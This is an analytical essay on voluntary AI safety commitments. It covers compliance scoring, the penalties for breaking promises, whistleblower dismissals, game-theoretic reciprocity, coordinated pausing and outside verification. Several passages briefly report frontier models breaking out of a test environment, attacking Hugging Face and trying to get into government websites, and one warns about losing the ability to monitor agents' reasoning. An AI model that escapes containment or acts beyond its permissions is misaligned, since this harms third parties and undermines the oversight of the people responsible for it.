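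There is far less evidence about whether the commitments reduced risk. King and Lenox could compare the emissions of chemical firms inside and outside Responsible Care because American factories had to report them. There is no similar record of the harm AI developers cause, and serious accidents have been too rare to be a basis for comparing companies. OpenAI had the highest score for compliance with the White House commitments, yet its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026. This accident shows that a high compliance score doesn't guarantee safety, but not that the commitments were useless, as there might have been more accidents without them.

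### Why early signatories score higher

Wang and colleagues found that the seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 scored an average of 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. The gap was larger between the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which averaged 74%, and the other ten companies, which averaged 41%. These differences do not necessarily show that commitments work.

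Signing early or joining the Forum may not in itself make a company more responsible. Companies decided for themselves whether to join, and those already doing much of what the White House asked gave up least by signing. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better. They doubt that the group's extra two months explain the difference, because both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the cut-off.

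Suppose, with invented numbers, that each early signatory already met 20 of the 30 indicators before signing, each late one met 12, and signing led every company to meet one more. The early group would then score 70% and the late group 43%. Signing would have added about 3 percentage points to every company's score, and the 27-point gap between the groups would have existed before anyone signed. Someone who looked only at the final scores might wrongly credit that gap to early signing.

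The two patterns also largely reflect the same companies, since six of the seven early signatories belong to the Forum. The exception, Inflection, scored 37%, below the later group's average. Without Inflection, the early group's average is the same as the Forum's. One company can't settle the matter, but its score doesn't support the idea that signing early was enough to produce a high score.

Forum membership may also have helped companies keep their commitments, because the Forum publishes technical reports partly meant for that purpose and its members can learn from one another. Membership also earned companies a point directly, because Wang and colleagues counted the Forum as a place where companies share information about risks. That indicator is worth about 3 percentage points, a small part of the difference of 34. The members are also some of the richest companies in the world, or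 have backing from them. Because they can afford large safety teams and people to write reports, they would probably have scored well on many indicators without the Forum.

Researchers could learn more by scoring companies before and after a commitment and comparing them with similar companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once. The Future of Life Institute's index comes closer because it keeps most of its indicators the same between editions and includes two companies that did not sign the Seoul commitments. But both are Chinese and work under different laws from most of the signatories, so they make a poor comparison group. The first edition also came out after the White House and Seoul commitments were made, so the index has no scores from before the companies signed.

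## What it costs a developer to break a promise

A promise with no legal force can still bind a developer if breaking it would drive away staff, customers or investors. No regulator fined the companies that scored lowest on the White House commitments, but a few laws do penalize companies for breaking voluntary promises.

### Paying in advance and paying for a breach

Governments have a similar problem when they threaten a rival or promise to defend an ally, because they can say such things without meaning them. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to show they mean it. They can sink costs by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands, for instance by taking a public position that would lose them support at home if they backed down.

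AI developers both sink costs and tie their hands. Anthropic sank costs when it gave up revenue by holding back Mythos. That suggests its managers take the danger seriously, but the revenue is gone whatever they do next, so losing it gives them no new reason to hold back another model. A developer ties its hands when it names a date for publishing its safety framework, because everyone can see if it misses the date.

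Suppose two developers each promise to delay a risky model by three months. One spends $100 million on a new safety laboratory to show that it is serious. The other signs contracts that require it to pay its customers $100 million if it releases the model early. A rival then catches up, and the delay would now cost each developer $80 million in sales. The developer with the laboratory can save $80 million by breaking its promise. The one with the contracts would save the same amount but owe its customers $100 million, a net loss of $20 million, so it waits and never has to pay them.

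In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. The model's leaders never bluff, whichever method they use. Fearon notes that real leaders sometimes do, which the model doesn't explain. A developer that expects nobody to notice a breach has an obvious opportunity to bluff.

### When a penalty deters

A purely self-interested developer keeps a promise only if the chance of being caught (p) times the penalty (F) exceeds the gain from breaking it (G), or p × F > G.

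In an invented case, a developer has promised to run a three-month safety test before every release. Skipping the test once would bring it an extra $300 million. The penalty has to exceed the following amounts to deter it:

| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | $300 million |
| 50% | $600 million |
| 10% | $3 billion |
| 1% | $30 billion |

The penalty includes every loss that follows from discovery, such as lost customers, resignations and fines. But people may discover a breach and do nothing. If outsiders would notice the skipped test half the time, and act half of those times, the penalty has to exceed $1.2 billion.

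Penalties also have an upper limit, because a company can't lose more than it has. CBS News reports that Anthropic told investors that even the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Liability beyond what a developer could pay adds no deterrence. For breaches that could end in catastrophe, a better chance of early detection is therefore more useful than a larger fine.

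### Staff

A developer's own researchers are the most likely to notice a breach, and they are hard to replace. They can punish a breach by leaving, which hurts the developer more if they join a competitor. The most expensive departure so far is probably that of Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI because they doubted that it would develop AI safely. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) values the company they started in 2021 at around $1.5 trillion. OpenAI later lost more people to competitors. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, its co-founder John Schulman, who led its alignment work, moved to Anthropic in August 2024, and its safety lead Lilian Weng left that November and later joined another start-up.

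Resignations can also attract public attention. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes him accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him. In response, Anthropic cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

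Coxon objected to the whole direction of the industry, so his resignation is not evidence that Anthropic broke a particular promise. The AI employees' 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, is not evidence of a broken promise either. Its signatories asked for a government mechanism to slow development, which would limit their employers whether or not those companies had promised anything. But the letter may make future penalties more likely, because employees considering a protest now know that many colleagues share their concern.

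Leaving is a blunt penalty because a researcher can do it only once at each company, and it removes someone who might have noticed the next breach. Money also complicates the decision. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) predicts that the listing will make thousands of Anthropic's current and former employees millionaires on paper. Those who still hold shares will lose money if a scandal lowers the price, which gives them a reason to keep quiet, but rich employees can also more easily afford to resign.

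### Customers

Anthropic's revenue kept growing from July to September 2026, when news came out about the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but much more slowly than in the previous quarter. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) puts third-quarter revenue at about $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter. The company's figures for the year to September imply that revenue had risen by about 140% between the first and second quarters.

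thezvi attributes the slowdown mainly to the quality of the models rather than to the break-ins. Customers disliked several of Anthropic's releases and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI's sales also seem to have held up, even though its models had carried out the most serious attack. The Paypers cites an unnamed source who told Reuters in October that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and that growth had sped up after Astra's launch. Other press reports that autumn gave higher figures, so the exact amount is uncertain.

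Customers may still care about safety. OpenAI had released a better model and cut the prices of its cheaper ones, and either change could have hidden the loss of some worried customers. If Anthropic's revenue would have grown by 55% without the incidents (an invented figure), the incidents cost it about $900 million in one quarter, but its accounts would not show the loss. Customers who wanted to punish one of the two leading developers also had little reason to move to the other. Companies that have built products on a model need time to replace it, so some of the reaction may come later.

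The break-ins mostly harmed organisations other than the developers' own customers, who may react more strongly to a broken promise about their own data. Large customers can also act more effectively than individual subscribers. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, Anthropic expects to depend on a limited number of customers for the foreseeable future. Any of them could ask for a contract that lets it leave, or recover money, if Anthropic drops a specified safeguard.

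### Investors

Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that it had priced the 980 million shares in its stock offering at $83 each, and trading began the next day. WGCU reports that the company raised more than $107 billion, including from private sales to firms such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and that the shares ended their first day 17% above the offer price.

A company that sells shares to the American public must tell buyers what could hurt their investment. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned, among other things, that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It also warned that a serious accident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and regulation that would harm Anthropic too.

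Buyers can sue if a prospectus contains a false statement or leaves out something important. The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that this makes candour risky, because opposing lawyers and investors betting against the company can use a frank description of the danger against it. Such a description can also protect the company, since shareholders would struggle to claim that it hid the risk. That protection is weaker if the company describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed Facebook's shareholders to sue over such warnings about the misuse of users' data.

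Securities law therefore punishes a company for misleading investors about its conduct, not for the conduct itself. Anthropic could drop a safety commitment, tell its shareholders promptly and accurately, and probably face no claim from them. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) also points out that Anthropic's prospectus gives no assurance that the company will achieve its stated purpose of benefiting humanity.

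Shareholders can't easily replace the managers either, because the founders and the trust keep control. Shareholders can sell their shares, but a lower price would not immediately leave Anthropic short of money. Thezvi calculates that it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments before the offering. He also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so it may need investors' goodwill again. A lower price would also affect the founders, who own about 10% of the company, according to The Paypers. Their stake is worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, so a 10% fall would cost them about $15 billion on paper.

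It's much less clear that investors would sell because of a broken safety promise. Estimates of Anthropic's value fell in the weeks before the offering, when its models were in the news for trying to get into government websites, but The Paypers links the cuts to a briefing on the company's finances and a drop in technology shares. Investors may even prefer a breach. If a developer earns $300 million more by skipping a promised three-month delay, its shareholders have reason to welcome the breach unless they expect it to cost at least as much later.

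### When the law enforces a voluntary promise

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. It considers a claim deceptive if the claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. If a developer advertises a promise to test every model for a certain danger but skips the tests, the FTC can treat the promise as a false claim about the product, even though no consumer law required the developer to make it.

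On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed a broad inquiry into AI companies. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that it covers unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers. Two weeks later the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says the demands cover safety incidents, safeguards and some marketing material. Investigators could use the documents to compare what the companies told the public with what they did. The day before the FTC sent its demands, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws.

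An investigation does not establish guilt, and when this inquiry became public, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations or what action might follow (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order telling the company to stop, and can seek a fine if the company violates the order. In 2025 the maximum was $53,088 per violation, so the total could be large for a product with millions of users. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. The prospect of a fine seven years later does little to deter a developer worried about the next three months. The FTC would also struggle to show that a promise about training schedules affects what consumers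 buy.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies more directly to safety frameworks. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow it. The developer still decides much of what the framework contains, but the state can enforce the safeguards it publishes there.

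Only California's attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter. In the invented case of the skipped test, a single $1 million fine could not deter the developer even if it were certain to be caught, so most of the penalty would have to come from the publicity of a lawsuit. The law also lets a developer replace a strict promise in its framework with a looser one, as long as it publishes any major change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

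### Punishing only those who promise

If penalties fall only on developers that make commitments, heavier penalties give every developer a reason to promise less, or to write "we aim to" instead of "we will."

A precise promise can hurt a company more than a vague one because reporters can compare it with what the company does. In 2023, for example, Anthropic promised to define the fourth of its AI Safety Levels, which require stricter safeguards for more dangerous models, by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company had set general thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had originally promised. Anthropic called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024.

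SB 53 creates a similar incentive. Anthropic's transparency page lists both a Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company wrote to satisfy SB 53, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which describes itself as voluntary and had gone through nine versions by July 2026. Keeping the documents separate probably lets Anthropic promise more in the voluntary one without risking a fine under SB 53. That may encourage ambition, but California may then be unable to enforce the company's most demanding promises. The FTC could still act if Anthropic misled consumers about them.

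One response is to stop developers from staying silent, as SB 53 does by requiring every large developer to publish a framework. A developer can still fill its framework with weak promises unless legislators set minimum standards. Customers and staff can also treat a vague promise as a bad sign. This gives a developer that wants their trust a reason to make promises specific enough that others could tell if it broke them.

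Another reply is to punish a hidden breach more heavily than an open change of policy. Suppose a precise promise would earn a developer trust worth $30 million, but there is a 25% chance that circumstances will later make it impractical to keep. If abandoning the promise always costs $200 million, the expected cost is $50 million, and the developer won't make it. If announcing and explaining the change in advance costs only $60 million, the expected cost falls to $15 million, and the promise is worth making. Secretly breaking it would still cost $200 million if discovered. The penalty for an open change must still be large enough to deter developers from dropping promises as soon as they become inconvenient.

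### Whether insiders can reveal a breach

No penalty works if nobody learns of the breach, and the people who know about it are usually employees. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

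Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, one of the outside groups that examined the attack. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property.

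OpenAI gave a different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the three researchers had described in a public letter. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also said that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and agreed with the letter that models should remain possible to monitor.

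Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, though it may have good reasons not to, such as privacy or the sensitivity of the information. The researchers have an interest in defending their reputations. A developer must be able to dismiss people who leak its methods or its models' weights, even if they work on safety, but a company could also use a confidentiality rule to remove a critic. OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on its superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

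The dismissals can discourage other employees from speaking up, even if OpenAI was entirely justified. The three researchers say that their former colleagues are now afraid to. If the chance that an employee reports a breach they see falls from one in two to one in ten, the penalty needed to deter the developer in the invented case rises from $600 million to $3 billion.

SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks if they report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't give the same protection to employees who talk to a private group such as METR. A developer that wants outside assessors to learn the truth could close part of this gap by agreeing in writing what its staff may tell them and letting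 someone independent review any dismissal over those conversations.

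## Restraint on condition that rivals do the same

If a developer breaks its promise of restraint, its rivals can punish it by abandoning their own. They have a stronger motive to act than most customers, because a careful developer loses ground when a competitor cheats. Such reciprocity can make restraint worthwhile even for two selfish developers, as long as they expect to keep competing and each can find out soon enough what the other is doing.

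### Why repetition helps

When two developers play the game only once and an accident lowers each one's payoff by 100, both go fast, because going fast has the higher expected payoff whatever the other does. A developer can expect 70 from going fast and 50 from being careful if the other is careful, or 35 and 10 if the other is fast. But real developers face the same choice with every new model, so each can base its next decision on what the other did last time.

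The two developers now play the game every month, with no set end. Both are careful until one discovers that the other has been fast, and from then on both are fast. The threat to switch is believable because a developer with a fast rival earns 35 by being fast and only 10 by being careful.

Whether the threat works depends on how much the developers value later earnings. The discount factor, δ, is what one unit of next month's earnings is worth today. If δ is 0.9, a developer values earning 100 next month as much as earning 90 now.

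A developer that stays careful earns 50 every month, which is worth 50/(1 − δ) today. If it cheats and its rival takes k months to notice, it earns 70 a month for k months and 35 a month after that. Those earnings are worth (70 − 35δᵏ)/(1 − δ) today. Staying careful is at least as good if 50 ≥ 70 − 35δᵏ, which gives:

δᵏ ≥ (70 − 50)/(70 − 35) ≈ 0.57

| Months until the rival notices (k) | Smallest δ at which restraint lasts |
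|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.87 |
| 12 | 0.95 |

Cheating is more attractive when it takes longer to discover, but ordinary impatience does little to prevent restraint. A company that discounts future earnings by 20% a year has a monthly discount factor (δ) of about 0.985, so it would keep its promise even if its rival needed three years to notice a breach.

The bigger problem is that the race may end. If it has a 3% chance of ending each month, whatever the developers do, the same company keeps its promise only if its rival would notice cheating within about a year. At 10% a month, the rival would have to notice in less than five months. If both developers know which month will be the last, neither has a reason to be careful that month, because cheating can't be punished afterward. Knowing this, they have no reason to be careful the month before either, and so on back to the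 start.

Cheating may also decide who wins. With a δ of 0.9, staying careful is worth 500, and cheating for one month before the rival responds is worth 385. But that month's head start might let the cheater win for good, after which it would earn 120 a month and the rival could no longer punish it. If the chance of that exceeds 15%, cheating is the better choice. Developers who expect AI to build its own successors may well believe that a short lead could become permanent, in which case the threat of retaliation won't restrain them much.

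Racing forever is also a harsh response to what may be a misunderstanding. A developer might see a rival release a model early and assume that it skipped its tests, when the tests had gone well. The two could instead agree to race for a fixed time after a breach and then go back to being careful. One month of racing lowers a cheater's payoff by 15, which is less than the 20 it gained by cheating for a month. Two months are enough to deter cheating if δ is at least 0.76.

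### Matching pledges and threshold pledges

A developer that makes a matching pledge restrains itself and invites its rivals to do the same. Until they do, it is the only careful developer, which earns it 10 a month in the game. Matching pledges therefore suit measures that put the first mover at little disadvantage, such as admitting outside evaluators, which need not delay a model.

A threshold pledge takes effect only when enough rivals have signed. With two developers and a threshold of two, signing carries no risk. If the rival also signs, each earns 50 instead of 35, and if it doesn't, both keep racing and still earn 35. But the pledge has to be binding once it takes effect, or each developer could sign and then go fast.

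With more developers, it is harder to set the number that must sign before the pledge takes effect. If all of them must sign, any one can block it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and some still have not. A lower threshold avoids this problem but lets some developers stay out. If four signatures out of six are enough, each developer would like to be one of the two that remain free to race.

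*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from AI employees, says each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory, John Schulman, then chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like developers to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government gets involved.

### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that developers should all pause when any of them finds a dangerous capability. Their scheme has five steps:

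1. Developers or outsiders test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models.
3. Other developers are told, and they pause work on similar models too.
4. The developer secures the model, investigates the failure and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume work only after reaching agreed safety thresholds.

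The pause would cover training, release and the publication of related research. Developers would also restrict access to similar models they had already released. They can't restrict access to open-weight models, so participants would have to stop publishing the weights of their most advanced models.

A shared pause could make developers more honest about their own tests. A developer that must pause alone when it finds a dangerous capability has a reason not to look hard for one. It loses less by reporting the danger if its rivals must pause too. However, Alaga and Schuett point out that a developer that has fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

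The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who enforces the pause:

| Version | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | The developers, through a contract with penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests every participant's models | The auditor |
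| Legal requirement | A regulator that can impose fines | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett consider voluntary pausing the easiest version to achieve but the least desirable. They doubt that developers would sign a binding contract with one another, and note that a signatory could pay the penalty and carry on. They find the mutual auditor particularly promising because it applies the same tests to everyone and can partly monitor compliance. In the repeated game, such an auditor would help rivals discover a breach sooner. But developers would have to trust it with decisions that could cost them billions of dollars in revenue.

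Alaga and Schuett's proposal for coordinated pausing leaves open how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause, and how closely another model must resemble it to be covered. A developer could exploit either gap to keep training. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Amodei wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. Under coordinated pausing, though, whether Google or xAI had to stop would have depended on how similar their models were to OpenAI's.

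### Punishing only those who sign

A pausing agreement would penalise only signatories that broke it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), a paper by Han and colleagues, suggests that this can work better than penalising everyone who takes risks. It models a race for supremacy in a field of AI using evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies spread through a population.

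In the paper's model, punishing all risk-taking can lead to outcomes that are bad for society, which the paper describes as over-regulation. The alternative is to let developers choose whether to enter a binding agreement to act safely, and to sanction those that break it. This approach led to socially beneficial outcomes in every short-race scenario the paper considers, whether fellow developers or an institution imposed the sanctions.

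In the two-developer game, a fine of 40 on every fast developer makes both careful, even when speed is harmless and customers would benefit from getting new models sooner. If only signatories pay the fine, developers have no reason to sign when speed is harmless. When an accident would cost each of them 100, both gain by signing, because each earns 50 if both are careful and 35 if both go fast. A signatory that goes fast alone gets 70 minus the fine, or 30, so it stays careful.

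But developers sign only if they expect to suffer from accidents themselves. If the public bears all the damage, two fast developers still earn 50 each, the same as two careful ones, so neither gains by signing. A fine on every fast developer would then be the better policy, despite the risk of over-regulation.

### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a joint promise to train less or release later could look like one. Courts have good reason to be suspicious of such promises, because executives could also cite safety to defend an agreement meant to raise prices. In the game, a joint promise to be careful is worth 15 to each developer because it prevents accidents. Two companies could gain the same amount at their customers' expense by agreeing to release fewer models and charge more for them.

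Developers might avoid the antitrust problem by each signing a separate contract with an auditor or an industry body, since they would make no agreement with one another. Alaga and Schuett think this is likely, though they say they are not antitrust experts. They also note that governments have granted other industries exemptions on matters of public importance. A developer that slows down on its own needs no exemption, but it can't be sure that others will follow.

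The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how urgent an antitrust exemption is. Amodei wants waivers because he thinks the law could block coordination on the pace of development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that companies need not wait for an exemption or a new law before they start giving the public more confidence in their safety, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* The two positions are compatible, because OpenAI can admit evaluators without consulting Anthropic, but the two companies can't set a common limit on training without some kind of agreement.

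### When one developer's conduct lowers another's standards

Reciprocity can also weaken restraint, because a developer may relax its safeguards when a rival does. OpenAI wrote this possibility into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause attracted criticism.

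OpenAI's reasoning is strongest for misuse. Refusing criminals dangerous help prevents less harm if they can already get it from a rival's unprotected model. The reasoning is much weaker for accidents inside OpenAI, since a rival's carelessness does not make OpenAI's own agents less likely to break out of a test environment.

The clause is also a poor threat. In the repeated game, a developer stays careful because it would suffer if its rival stopped being careful. But a developer that releases a high-risk system without safeguards may not mind if OpenAI does the same. None of the four conditions requires OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival later improves. *OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework* describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks.

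Anthropic made a larger change to its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the 2023 version, it promised to pause training whenever its models became more powerful than its safeguards could handle, even if it faced ordinary competition. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a policy under which it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might become less safe.

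The familiar objection that pausing hands rivals the lead has some force. But a promise to pause is most needed in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest, and the new policy lets Anthropic continue in exactly that situation. The company also judges for itself whether it has a significant lead. The Future of Life Institute's experts were among those who criticized this retreat.

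The new condition isn't reciprocal either. If two developers are equally advanced and each promises to pause only when it is well ahead, neither pauses, even if both would prefer to. A promise to pause if the other does would at least give them a way to pause together. Because the leading American developers are so closely matched, the policy may rarely require a pause. Anthropic still delayed pretraining that November, so its written policy doesn't fully predict its conduct.

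### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed a form of restraint that depends more on what rivals do. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thought that by 2026 an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He used "pacing" to mean that developers should take enough time to make their models safe and let outside evaluators confirm it.

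Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each developer admits embedded evaluators, as Anthropic committed to do whether or not its rivals followed. Next, with help from their governments, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, those governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states, which raises separate problems of trust and verification. Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in this order, but it makes sense to start with the evaluators, because developers will be reluctant to slow down together if they can't check on one another.

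Within nine hours, the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Their endorsements committed them to very different things:

- **OpenAI:** Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as Anthropic.
- **Google DeepMind:** Demis Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that the details still needed work. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reports that he linked it to his company's own call for an industry-wide standards body.
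- **xAI:** Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." He later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from release, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports.

Only Altman replied with a matching pledge. Musk's qualification removes much of the restraint, since a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Musk also had a commercial reason to be friendly. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that Anthropic was a major customer for his data-centre capacity.

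Meta and Nvidia later signed the White House Accord. It calls for outside auditors but sets no limit on the pace of development, so signing it doesn't show that they accept the rest of Amodei's plan. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent auditors but also insisted that open-source models must be able to thrive and that a handful of companies must not control the technology.

Some critics share Nadella's worry about control and also doubt Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. If every developer slows by the same amount, the leader stays in front. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the resulting rules would burden new companies far more than established ones. Neither objection shows that a slower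 pace would be less safe, but both are good reasons not to let the leading developers write the rules alone.

Other critics think the plan asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control. The blogger thezvi questions whether Anthropic needs to be at the front. Amodei believes that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better safety practices, but he concedes that a company that is behind can also do this to some extent. Thezvi replies that by racing to stay ahead, Anthropic also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence sooner.

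### What followed by December

The proposal for embedded evaluators has led to the most action. OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and by the end of November Amodei had reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

The developers have no common limit on the pace of progress. Each has slowed down on its own terms, OpenAI for 11 days in September and Anthropic by delaying pretraining. Both have also kept releasing advanced models. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November and that both companies say they aim to moderate the pace, not stop.

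Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei said this delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). He suggested 60 to 90 days for a law that would bind every frontier developer. Caution about an untested measure may explain part of the difference, but it is also what one would expect from a company that will accept much more delay if its rivals must accept it too.

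OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, came out on the same day as Amodei's second essay and called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. OpenAI wants careful developers to be able to slow down without falling behind competitors.

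A shared threshold requires a shared measure of progress. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower figure is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely continuations. OpenAI has published its own models' figures to encourage others to adopt the measure.

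Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a trigger for mutual restraint. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between developers and don't capture improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A developer could cross an agreed threshold while reporting a permitted figure, and its rivals would keep restraining themselves without getting the same restraint in return.

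## How outsiders can check a developer without exposing its secrets

A developer could settle many doubts about its conduct by publishing its internal records, but its rivals would read them too. It can instead let an outside evaluator study the records and publish a verdict.

In an invented example, a developer is safer than outsiders think, and convincing them would be worth $300 million to it. Publishing its records would convince everyone, but rivals would copy methods worth $500 million, so it doesn't publish. Showing the records only to an evaluator costs $50 million in staff time and leak risk. Outsiders who see only the verdict are half convinced, which is worth $150 million, so the developer gains $100 million. If outsiders believed the evaluator would approve anything, the developer would spend the $50 million for nothing. It therefore has some reason to choose an evaluator known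 for independence, even though a lenient one would be more comfortable.

### Four steps of verification

Verification requires a checkable claim, access to the evidence, an independent judgement, and a report the public can rely on. It can fail at any of these steps.

Some claims are too vague to check. Outsiders can't verify that a developer used a tenth of its computing power for safety research until the developer explains which work counts. A precise claim can still leave out something important. A developer might truthfully report that every model it released passed a test, even though a stronger model that only its own engineers use had failed.

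An outside check can fail because the developer decides what the evaluator sees. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that assesses frontier models, had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR reached any conclusion. The dispute over OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power depends on the same kind of figure.

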